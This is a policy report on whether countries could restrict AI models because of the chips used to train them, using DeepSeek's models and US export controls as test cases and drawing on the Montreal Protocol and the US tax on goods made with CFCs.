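# DeepSeek's models as a test of input-based controls on AI

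## Background: chips, models and rules about how a product was made

An input-based control on artificial intelligence (AI) restricts a model because of what its developer used to make it. The relevant input here is the AI chip, the specialised processor on which companies train large models, because the United States already limits who may buy the best ones. For example, a group of states might agree not to sell advanced chips to countries outside the group, but a company in one of those countries might get the chips anyway, train a model on them, and offer the model to customers inside the group. The model would arrive as a file or an online service, with no chip crossing the border, and the receiving state would have to decide whether to admit it.

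No AI agreement contains a rule for this case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that international proposals for governing computing power were still conceptual or in early negotiations in April 2026. But the United States has export controls, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has made a series of models using chips that range from lawfully sold to allegedly smuggled. The American controls can stand in for those of a treaty, and the models can serve as test cases.

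### What a made-with rule is

A made-with rule restricts a product because its maker used a controlled input, even if the product contains none of that input. Bans on goods made with forced labour are made-with rules, since a shirt carries no trace of who sewed it. Most product rules concern contents. If a country bans refrigerators that contain a certain gas, an inspector can open one and test it. Other rules concern what a product can do. If a regulator refuses models that give usable help with building a weapon, an inspector can run a model and grade its answers. Inspecting the product can settle either question, at least in principle, but it may not show how the product was made. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a precedent for made-with rules. It obliged its members to study limits on importing goods "produced with, but not containing" the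 controlled chemicals from states that had not joined.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on the developer. This threshold resembles a made-with rule, but it is based on the amount of computing used in training, regardless of where the chips came from, as a rough substitute for measuring what the model can do. A made-with rule could apply to a small, weak model trained on forbidden chips but not to a large, dangerous one trained on permitted chips.

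Two models with identical weights behave identically, whatever chips were used to train them, so a state cannot justify a rule about how a model was made by pointing to a danger in the model itself. It has to argue that the rule protects the chip controls by making them less profitable to evade.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to withhold, while chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. A government can count chips and block their export. Large-scale training is also hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in one data centre and a great deal of power. A made-with rule extends control from chips, where enforcement is comparatively easy, to models, where by the same argument it is hard.

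### From chips to weights

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. Its usefulness for training depends on how fast it calculates, moves numbers in and out of its memory, and exchanges results with the other chips training the same model. Export rules have set limits on all three speeds at one time or another.

The arithmetic adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Before training begins, the developer's software gives every weight a pseudorandom starting value, a step called initialization. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After each batch of text, the software changes the weights slightly in a way that would have improved those predictions. Pre-training usually takes most of the computing in a model's final training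 run.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. The developer may train it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Sastry and colleagues call this stage "enhancement". The developer, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, can do it months later and on different chips from those used in pre-training.

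Training produces a file of weights. The file contains no part of any chip, and its owner can copy it and run it on other hardware. A model has open weights when its developer publishes this file so that anyone may download, run and modify the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Outsiders usually estimate it from two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

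Parameters here are the same as weights. The formula counts only the active ones because many recent models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their weights on any given token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

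A hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (10<sup>13</sup>), or 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations to train. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the run takes 1.25 million chip-hours, which is 26 days on 2,000 chips. On chips half as fast, the same training compute takes 2.5 million chip-hours. An enforcer can therefore use an estimate of training compute to judge roughly how large a run was, but not to identify which chips were used.

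The estimate also covers only the main training run. It leaves out abandoned runs, smaller experiments, and the computation a model uses to generate text for itself during reinforcement learning, all of which may have used other chips.

### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls, mainly through licences. An exporter who wants to send a chip above certain performance limits to China must first apply for a licence, and BIS decides under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will normally refuse. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without presuming it will refuse. In this report, a "controlled chip" is any AI chip that a seller may not ship to certain countries or buyers, or may ship to them only with a licence.

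Nearly all the chips at issue come from the American company Nvidia. The A100 belongs to an older generation. The H100, H800, H200 and H20 belong to the Hopper generation. The B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to Hopper's successor, Blackwell.

For much of this history, Nvidia designed chips to fit under a limit and the government then moved the limit. The rules of October 2022 required licences for the A100 and H100. Nvidia then brought out the H800, a Hopper chip with slower links between chips, which the rules did not cover. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. According to the trade-law notice *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, that rule also kept the previous year's China-wide licensing and closed loopholes in it. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the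 AI Chip Ban on China* reports that H20 exports were halted in April 2025 and that the halt was reversed about three months later.

For the H200, the government instead loosened its policy on an existing chip. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review for chips that stay below two limits. A chip's "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, must be below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

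The exporter must also certify that US customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as it has shipped for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify. In parallel, Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

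All other applications still face a presumption of denial. The Blackwell B200 has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, well over the limit, though the rule does not name Blackwell.

US permission to export chips to China did not lead to steady sales. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. China also had its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries under them came in August, and that most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and stopped, although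 the US approval remained in place, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) recounts. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

US status of Nvidia chips for sale to China, October 2022 to December 2026:

| Chip | Under the October 2022 rules | Under the rule in force from 17 November 2023 | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
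|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence required | Licence required | Below the performance limits for case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
| H800 | No licence needed | Licence required | Licence still required |
| H20 | Not yet on sale | No licence needed at first | Exports halted April 2025; US let them resume about July 2025; no Hopper shipments as of November 2026 |
| H200 | Not yet on sale | Licence required, presumption of denial | Case-by-case review since 15 January 2026; first deliveries under Chinese import licences August 2026; no Hopper shipments as of November 2026 |
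| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | Not yet on sale | Licence required, presumption of denial | Presumption of denial continues |

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the type of chip. Since 17 November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence even for chips that go to a subsidiary elsewhere. There was some doubt about this requirement after the government dropped a broader set of rules in 2025, but BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed it, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

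A Chinese company can also train a model on rented chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply such companies with a significant volume of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 each. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule also dropped a control on model weights that the government had never enforced. The law firm calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", so it may be unclear whether training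 a model on rented chips before November 2026 involved a breach.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also co-founded. Three of its models matter for this report, and all have open weights, which means anyone can download them. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, came out on 26 December 2024. The company then trained V3 further to reason through problems at length, and released the result as DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 competed with leading American models, and its release made DeepSeek known worldwide. DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026.

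DeepSeek itself said it trained V3 on H800 chips, but the central claim about V4's chips is an allegation. It holds that the company used Blackwell chips, which no one could lawfully have sold to it without a licence.

### Two versions of the rule and five facts to prove

The test below was devised to compare these models and does not come from a treaty or statute. It uses American controls in place of a treaty's. They are an imperfect substitute because one government writes them, aims them largely at one country, and can reverse them within months, as it did with the H20. A treaty's list of controlled chips would presumably change more slowly, and its members would have to agree on it.

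A made-with rule could take two forms. The chip-list version applies whenever the developer trained the model on a listed type of chip, however it obtained the chip. The breach version applies only when someone obtained or used the chips in breach of the controls.

The chip-list version is easier to apply because nobody has to trace a purchase. Taken literally, though, it would cover most leading American models, which also run on Nvidia hardware, so it makes sense only for models from non-parties. Even then it would penalise a Chinese company that trained on H200s it had bought under an American licence. The drafters would also have to choose a date, because the H800 needed no licence when it first went on sale but needed one by the end of 2023, and a developer might buy it before the change and train on it afterwards. The breach version avoids punishing lawful buyers, but the enforcer must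 reconstruct a transaction that those involved had good reason to conceal.

To apply a made-with rule to a particular model, an enforcer would have to establish up to five facts:

1. The type of chip. "Nvidia chips" is not enough when an H20 and a B200 have such different legal positions.
2. The legal status of the chips. This depends on when the sale took place, who the buyer and its parent company were, where the chips stood, and whether there was a licence. Only the breach version needs it.
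3. The link between the chips and this model. A company may own several kinds of chip and use one for experiments, another for training and a third to serve customers.
4. The amount of use. A rule would need a minimum, or a single afternoon's test on a forbidden chip could taint a model. It would also have to say whether post-training counts, and whether discarded runs do.
5. The identity of the item. The file or service at the border must be the model in question or derive from it, even if somebody has since retrained it and given it another name.

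Few tools exist for proving how a model was made. Export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no means of doing either. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of chips and compulsory reporting of training compute. A registry would help establish the type and legal status of chips, and reports would help establish how much they were used, although governments that set compute thresholds have so far had to trust developers' figures. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, but a developer with its own data centre leaves no such records with anyone else. When the data centre cooperates, software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but this doesn't show which model was trained,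 which an enforcer needs to know.

Chips that metered their own use could supply a better record. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. None of this would help with the chips already in China. For models that exist now, an enforcer has to rely on the developer's disclosures, what investigators can find out about chip purchases, and any traces the hardware may have left in the published files.

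## Goods made with CFCs: a treaty clause found unworkable and a US import tax

Governments met a similar problem in the late 1980s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that led to the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. Once released, they rose into the stratosphere and destroyed ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Electronics factories used one of them, CFC-113, as a solvent to wash dirt and soldering residue off circuit boards. The solvent then evaporated into the air. The finished board might hold almost none of it, so a customs officer could not easily tell the board from one washed with something harmless.

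The Protocol's members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs from countries outside the treaty, but decided a ban was unworkable. The United States taxed these goods, using standard estimates when an importer could not find out what the factory had used.

### Article 4 and trade with non-parties

Article 4 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* restricts members' trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined. A later review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), identifies two aims of these restrictions: to bring every state into the treaty and to stop industries from moving to states outside it. If a member limited its supply of CFC-113, an electronics company that used it to wash circuit boards could move the washing to a non-party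 and ship the boards back. Banning imports of CFC-113 and of goods containing it would not affect that trade, because the washed boards don't contain the chemical.

The article therefore deals with three kinds of import, each harder to police than the one before. The first is the chemicals themselves. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs, and the related fire-fighting chemicals called halons, from non-parties on 1 January 1990. They had to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993.

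Paragraph 3 covers products that contain the chemicals. The parties had to list these products, and each party that did not object to the list had to ban imports of them from non-parties within a year. The list took effect in May 1992 with six categories, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. Even for these products, the delegates who worked on the list discussed "complications" and enforcement as well as its merits, according to the *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the treaty's secretariat.

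Paragraph 4 concerns products "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals, such as the washed circuit board. It gave members until 1 January 1994 to determine whether they could feasibly ban or restrict imports of these products from non-parties. If so, they would draw up another list and follow the same procedure.

Paragraph 8 of the article also lets a meeting of the members exempt a non-party that complies with the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it. A single finding about a state can then clear all of its exports, so nobody has to investigate each factory. An AI agreement could include a similar exemption for a state that controlled its own chips and opened its records, though that state would have to be willing to cooperate.

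### Why the members dropped the made-with ban

In 1992 the members asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, to study the question and report by 31 March 1993, as UNEP's *Decision IV/27* records. Stephen Andersen, one of the panel's chairs, presented its conclusions to a working group in Geneva that summer.

According to UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993), Andersen explained that many kinds of products made with the chemicals kept no trace of them, and that others kept traces a laboratory could detect only with great difficulty. The best method, gas chromatography, separates a mixture of gases so that a detector can identify each one, but using it at borders would have raised "many administrative, technical and regulatory problems". Andersen added that industry might stop using the chemicals before any testing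 system was ready, and that almost every country with the potential to export such goods had already joined the treaty.

According to the OECD, the panel also concluded that the cost of detection would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. The goods ranged widely, from electronics to flash-frozen food, and each item accounted for very little CFC. The panel saw especially little hope of detecting solvents used in electronics, because they would leave no trace.

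The members accepted this advice in Bangkok in 1993. UNEP's *Decision V/17* states that a ban or restriction was not feasible "at this stage" and asks the panel to review the matter regularly. Later reviews do not seem to have changed the answer. In 1997 the OECD thought it possible but unlikely that the members would ever use the clause. They have since extended the ban on trade in chemicals to several more substances, including the pesticide methyl bromide, but the amended treaty has no clause on goods made with these additions. The OECD explains that it was practically impossible to verify whether a producer had used methyl bromide.

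The panel's reasons apply only partly to AI. Detection is at least as hard for a model as for a circuit board. But a ban on goods made with CFCs would have achieved little, because the chemicals were already being phased out and the main exporters had already joined the treaty. Neither is true of AI chips, which nobody plans to phase out, and a made-with rule would matter most if a state with capable AI developers stayed outside the agreement. The possible benefit is therefore much larger for AI, so the panel's judgement that a ban was not worthwhile does not settle the question.

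### The American tax

Congress took a different approach in 1989. Sections 4681 and 4682 of the US tax code, in force since 1 January 1990, tax ozone-depleting chemicals and imported products made with them. The tax on an import equals the tax that would have been due on the chemicals used to make it had they been sold in the United States. An importer of foreign boards therefore paid an amount matching the tax an American factory paid on its solvent.

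The tax covers imports from all countries, including members of the Protocol. It applies even if the foreign factory broke no law, as was true of many, because developing countries had until 2010 to phase out most of these chemicals. The tax resembles the chip-list version of a made-with rule in this respect.

The Treasury regulation *Sec. 52.4682-3 Imported taxable products*, as published by Tax Notes, defines what counts as using a chemical. Solvent that escapes into the air while workers clean a circuit board counts in full. Coolant in the factory's air conditioning counts only to the extent that its cost is properly attributable to the boards. Foam packaging around the finished product does not count, but chemicals used to make any of the product's components do.

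The calculation itself is simple:

tax = number of items × pounds of chemical per item × base rate per pound × ozone-depletion factor

The ozone-depletion factor measures how much damage a chemical does compared with a standard CFC. It is 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.1 for methyl chloroform, another solvent. The base rate rises every year. Customs papers give the number of items. Only the weight of chemical per item depends on what happened inside a foreign factory, and the regulation provides three ways to fix it:

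- Under the exact method, the importer proves the weight with "sufficient and reliable information", usually from the manufacturer.
- Failing that, the importer uses the Imported Products Table, which assigns a standard weight to each type of product.
- If the Table lists the product but gives no weight, the tax is 1% of the product's value on entry. This covers electronic games, for example.

The Table identifies products by name and tariff heading, the customs code that every importer already must declare. Treasury based the weight listed for each product on the "predominant method" of making it. The Table lists 0.0386 pound of CFC-113 for a television and 0.03567 pound for a laptop. Electronic goods without an entry are assigned 0.0004 pound per dollar of value. Floppy disk drives and toasters are on a separate list of untaxed goods. A manufacturer or importer who thinks a weight is wrong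 can ask Treasury to change it, but must supply the data.

Take an importer who brought in 100,000 circuit cards for ordinary computers in 2006 and had no records from the factory. The Table gives 0.1408 pound of CFC-113 for each card. The base rate that year was $10.30, so the tax was

100,000 × 0.1408 × $10.30 × 0.8 = $116,019

or about $1.16 a card. If the manufacturer could prove that it had used only 0.05 pound on each card, the bill would fall to $41,200. If it had used no taxable chemical and could prove it, there would be nothing to pay.

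An importer may not always want to know the true figure. The *Excise Tax Ozone Depleting Chemicals Audit Techniques Guide* (2007), an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual for federal tax examiners, works through a case with the same number of boards in the same year, in which the manufacturer certifies 0.275 pound a board and the tax comes to $226,600. An importer with that supplier would have paid less without a certificate, using the Table amount. Standard estimates encourage clean producers to certify their actual use, but estimates close to the average also protect the worst producers. A state that used such estimates in a rule about AI models would need to set them high.

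The regulation allows overcharging. In one of its examples, a factory cleans the electronics of its video recorders with methyl chloroform, which does an eighth as much damage to the ozone layer as the same weight of CFC-113. An importer who cannot prove the weight used still pays tax as if the factory had used CFC-113.

The tax also has a *de minimis* exception for trivial amounts. The importer recalculates the tax at a rate of $1 a pound, and the product is exempt if the result is less than 0.1% of what it cost. For the computer card above, the recalculated tax is 0.1408 × $1 × 0.8, or about 11 cents, which would exempt any card that cost more than about $113. But the exception does not apply where a manufacturer used CFCs to make electronic components, so even a $500 card is taxable. The tax can work without a minimum here because a small amount of solvent adds only a small charge, whereas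 an import ban needs one because it has the same effect however little the manufacturer used.

### Letters from factories

An importer who wanted to pay less than the Table amount needed a letter from the manufacturer. The regulation suggests that a signed letter may be enough if it identifies the product and states the weight of each chemical, but in practice the IRS wanted more. Since 1994 its examiners have worked from a list of eight requirements. The letter must be an original on the manufacturer's letterhead, addressed to the importer and signed by an officer who can bind the company. It must state the weight of each chemical for each model and name the makers of the main components. It must also describe the manufacturer's national policy on ozone-depleting chemicals and explain what process replaced them, when it started and who sold the equipment. IRS lawyers later asked for the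 invoices for that equipment as well.

A company that only assembles a product cannot certify whether its circuit boards were washed with CFCs, because it did not wash them. The importer therefore needs a separate letter from each component maker. An AI developer that retrains another company's open weights would have the same problem, since it could document its own chips but not those used for the original training.

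Most of the letters were poor. The IRS describes vague statements, often copies or faxes, from junior employees with no authority to sign for the company. Many small suppliers said they had given up the chemicals by 1 January 1990, the day the tax began, when large American companies were still struggling to do so. The guide explains that suppliers kept sending such letters because they risked losing their American customers if they didn't. The letters still fell short after examiners told importers about the eight requirements, and a number of disputes went to the agency's appeals office.

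Some importers never asked for a letter at all. In 2010, twenty years after the tax began, The Tax Adviser's *Are You Properly Paying the Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Excise Tax?* warned that companies might not know they owed it. Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, counted about 2,500 businesses that filed the relevant form in 1993. That total includes businesses paying other environmental taxes, such as those on petroleum, so fewer must have declared goods made with CFCs. That number seems low for a country that imported so much electronic equipment, though some importers may have had nothing to declare.

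### Testing the boards

Until 2006 the IRS could rely only on the letters. It then began using a test it had commissioned from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The work took more than four years, according to *Detection of Banned and Restricted Ozone-Depleting Chemicals in Printed Circuit Boards* (2008).

*Analytical Method for the Detection of Ozone Depleting Chemicals* (Lee, Dockendorff and Wright, 2007) describes the procedure for detecting these solvents in a product. A technician removes the circuit board, seals it in a plastic bag and flushes the bag with pure helium, which carries any escaping vapour into a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen. Heating the trap then releases the vapour into a gas chromatograph. The technician takes two samples with the board at room temperature, warms it to 40°C and takes at least two more. If the signal for a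 solvent grows as the board warms, the solvent is coming from the board and is not just contamination in the helium. A second analysis with a different type of column, the tube in which the gases separate, confirms which solvent it is. The laboratory also tests an empty bag beforehand and records everyone who has handled the sample.

This is the same basic technique that the treaty's panel thought impractical in 1993, used on the products that it thought would keep no detectable trace. The panel was too pessimistic about the chemistry, at least for some boards, but it may still have been right that testing would be hard to administer. The IRS did not test goods as they arrived. An examiner who doubted a letter had to get a manager's approval and then apply to a specialist, who could refuse. Testing a few disputed products this way is much easier than screening every shipment from a non-party.

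The test also shows only that a solvent is present, not how much the factory used, because most of it evaporated long ago. A clean result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because boards slowly give off their solvent as they age. The IRS form for requesting a test includes a question about how long the product was in storage, presumably for this reason.

The first weakness hardly matters for the tax, because the examiner needs only a yes or no. If a test shows that a letter is false, the examiner can reject the letter and charge the Table amount. The test and the Table are more useful together than alone. The Tax Adviser reported that the IRS had stepped up its examinations and was reading the regulation strictly when it introduced the tests, and advised importers to prepare their documents carefully.

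### Who had to prove what

The treaty's panel assumed that the authorities would have to find evidence of CFCs before they could turn a product away, so a board with no detectable trace would get in. Under the American tax, the importer pays even when nobody knows whether CFCs were used. An IRS examiner has to establish only what the product is, how many units came in and what they were worth. An importer who wants a lower tax than the Table gives has to explain how the factory made the product.

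A made-with rule for AI could shift the burden of proof in the same way. The receiving state could presume that any large model from a non-party was made with controlled chips, and let the developer rebut this with chip invoices, cloud bills and data-centre logs. US export guidance already uses similar presumptions for some chips. The state would no longer have to trace the chips itself, although the IRS's experience suggests that it would receive many unconvincing rebuttals.

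There is good reason to be cautious about copying the tax, however, because errors do less harm in a tax than in a ban. In the regulation's example, the tax on 100 video recorders in 1991 is $6.42, or about six cents each. If the Table weight was twice what the factory used, the importer overpaid by about three cents a machine. A wrong presumption in a ban would keep a lawful model off the market altogether. States could avoid this by taxing the sale of such models instead, but a tax would do less to discourage a developer that cared more about having a capable model than about foreign revenue.

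The Table also relied on many factories making similar goods in similar ways, so that Treasury could identify a usual method and measure it. Few developers make large models, and a single developer may use several kinds of chip, so an average across developers would be a poor estimate for any particular model.

Finally, circuit boards pass through customs. Someone declares them under a tariff heading and is liable for the tax, and an official can hold the shipment or send a board to a laboratory. A model's weights may carry a numerical trace of the chip that generated their starting values, but people can download them from abroad without a customs declaration. When a company sells online access to its model, the state can at least question the seller. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them is an importer, and most of those people could not get a letter from the developer.

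## DeepSeek-V3: trained on H800 chips that were legal when first sold

For V3, DeepSeek published something close to the letters that the IRS wanted from factories. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran. It omits the date DeepSeek bought them, which largely determines whether a made-with rule would have caught V3.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

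DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and broke down the time as follows:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total estimates what the final run would have cost on rented chips, not what DeepSeek spent. The company also left out its earlier research and trial runs, some of which were large. Before relying on 8-bit arithmetic for V3, for example, it tested the method on a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, over roughly a trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the hardware by DeepSeek's own staff, puts training at 155 billion operations per token for V2 and 250 billion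 for V3. On those figures, one such test took about 4% as much computing as V3's whole pre-training, and DeepSeek needed a second run with 16-bit arithmetic for comparison.

During post-training, DeepSeek also used an early model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, before R1 itself came out. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training can hardly include the training of that earlier model, so an enforcer who wanted to trace every chip that contributed to V3 would have to investigate it too. Those 5,000 hours are also less than 0.2% of the total, or about two and a half hours' work for the whole cluster. If DeepSeek had done only the post-training on forbidden chips, a rule with any reasonable compute minimum would not have covered it, even though post-training turned V3 into a usable product.

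### Checking the figures

Anyone can test whether these numbers fit together. The chip-hours and the number of chips give the length of the run:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in all, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives the training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

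This is about a third of the amount at which the European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Dividing it by the pre-training time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second

An H800 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek would have used about 35% of that capacity. Zhao and colleagues report 39%. The difference comes from the formula, which gives 222 billion operations per token and leaves out part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones. With their count of 250 billion, the same calculation also gives 39%. They also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the pre-training hours in the earlier document.

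DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can handle up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the run was even further below the hardware's theoretical limit. The claim does not require an implausibly fast chip or an implausibly well-run cluster.

Nearly all the figures come from DeepSeek. An outsider can count the parameters in the published weights, but has to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and GPU-hours. The same number of GPU-hours would also fit 4,096 chips running for half as long.

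DeepSeek could not have trained V3 on older A100 chips in the same number of chip-hours. The A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is below the average speed of V3's run, and it has no 8-bit mode of the kind DeepSeek used. This comparison cannot distinguish the H800 from the H100, which does the same arithmetic exactly as fast but already needed a licence when the H800 went on sale. The hardware fingerprint in V3's weights cannot distinguish them either, because it identifies only the Hopper generation, to which both chips belong.

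### A chip designed around the limit

The two chips are so alike because Nvidia made few changes to the H100 beyond those needed to avoid the October 2022 rule. The rule covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds at once, one for processing performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). In the H800, Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects chips in the same server, from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It also reduced performance on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

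Nvidia left the H800 as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI. The H800's total processing performance is about 15,800 (989 trillion operations a second times 16 bits), more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Only its slower links between chips kept it outside the rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia broke no law by designing it this way.

A year later BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it would no longer use link speed as a test. It wrote in the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule covered the H800, although the chip itself had not changed.

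The start of the H800's licence requirement for China can be dated in several ways. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the chip would need a licence, under a rule due to take effect on 17 November. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that on 23 October the US government told Nvidia the requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, including the H800. A shipment from Nvidia to China on 1 November would therefore have needed a licence, even though the rule had not officially taken effect.

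Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the November deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). Li (2023), in *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China*, wrote that the Chinese internet companies Tencent and ByteDance had bought H800s in large quantities but had not yet received any. A rule that refers to the date of "sale" would have to specify whether it means the order or the delivery.

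### Making up for the slower links

Slow links were a serious handicap for V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, and each token uses only a few experts. In a typical layer, a token goes through one expert that all tokens share and eight of 256 others. DeepSeek spread these experts over eight servers with eight chips each, so data about every token had to travel between chips. Without special measures, moving the data would have taken about as long as the calculations.

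DeepSeek's engineers cut this traffic by allowing each token to use experts on at most four servers. The token's data crosses the network once to each of those servers, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. The engineers also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that keeps the chips calculating on some tokens while data about others is in transit. They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations across several chips and needs fast links. Each server had eight network cards, one per chip, to compensate for the weaker NVLink. The engineers also reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for handling traffic.

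Eight-bit numbers also helped, because they take up half as much space as 16-bit numbers in memory and on the network. But when an H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 values. In trials on smaller models, the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, then stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit arithmetic.

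This gives some support to DeepSeek's account of its chips, because a company with H100s would have had less reason to put so much effort into communication. The support is weak, however, because the network between servers is also a bottleneck for H100s.

### Nvidia's help and Nvidia's records

DeepSeek may have had help from Nvidia with this work. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the Commerce Secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency. Bloomberg Government used a phrase quoted in the letter for the headline of its report, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

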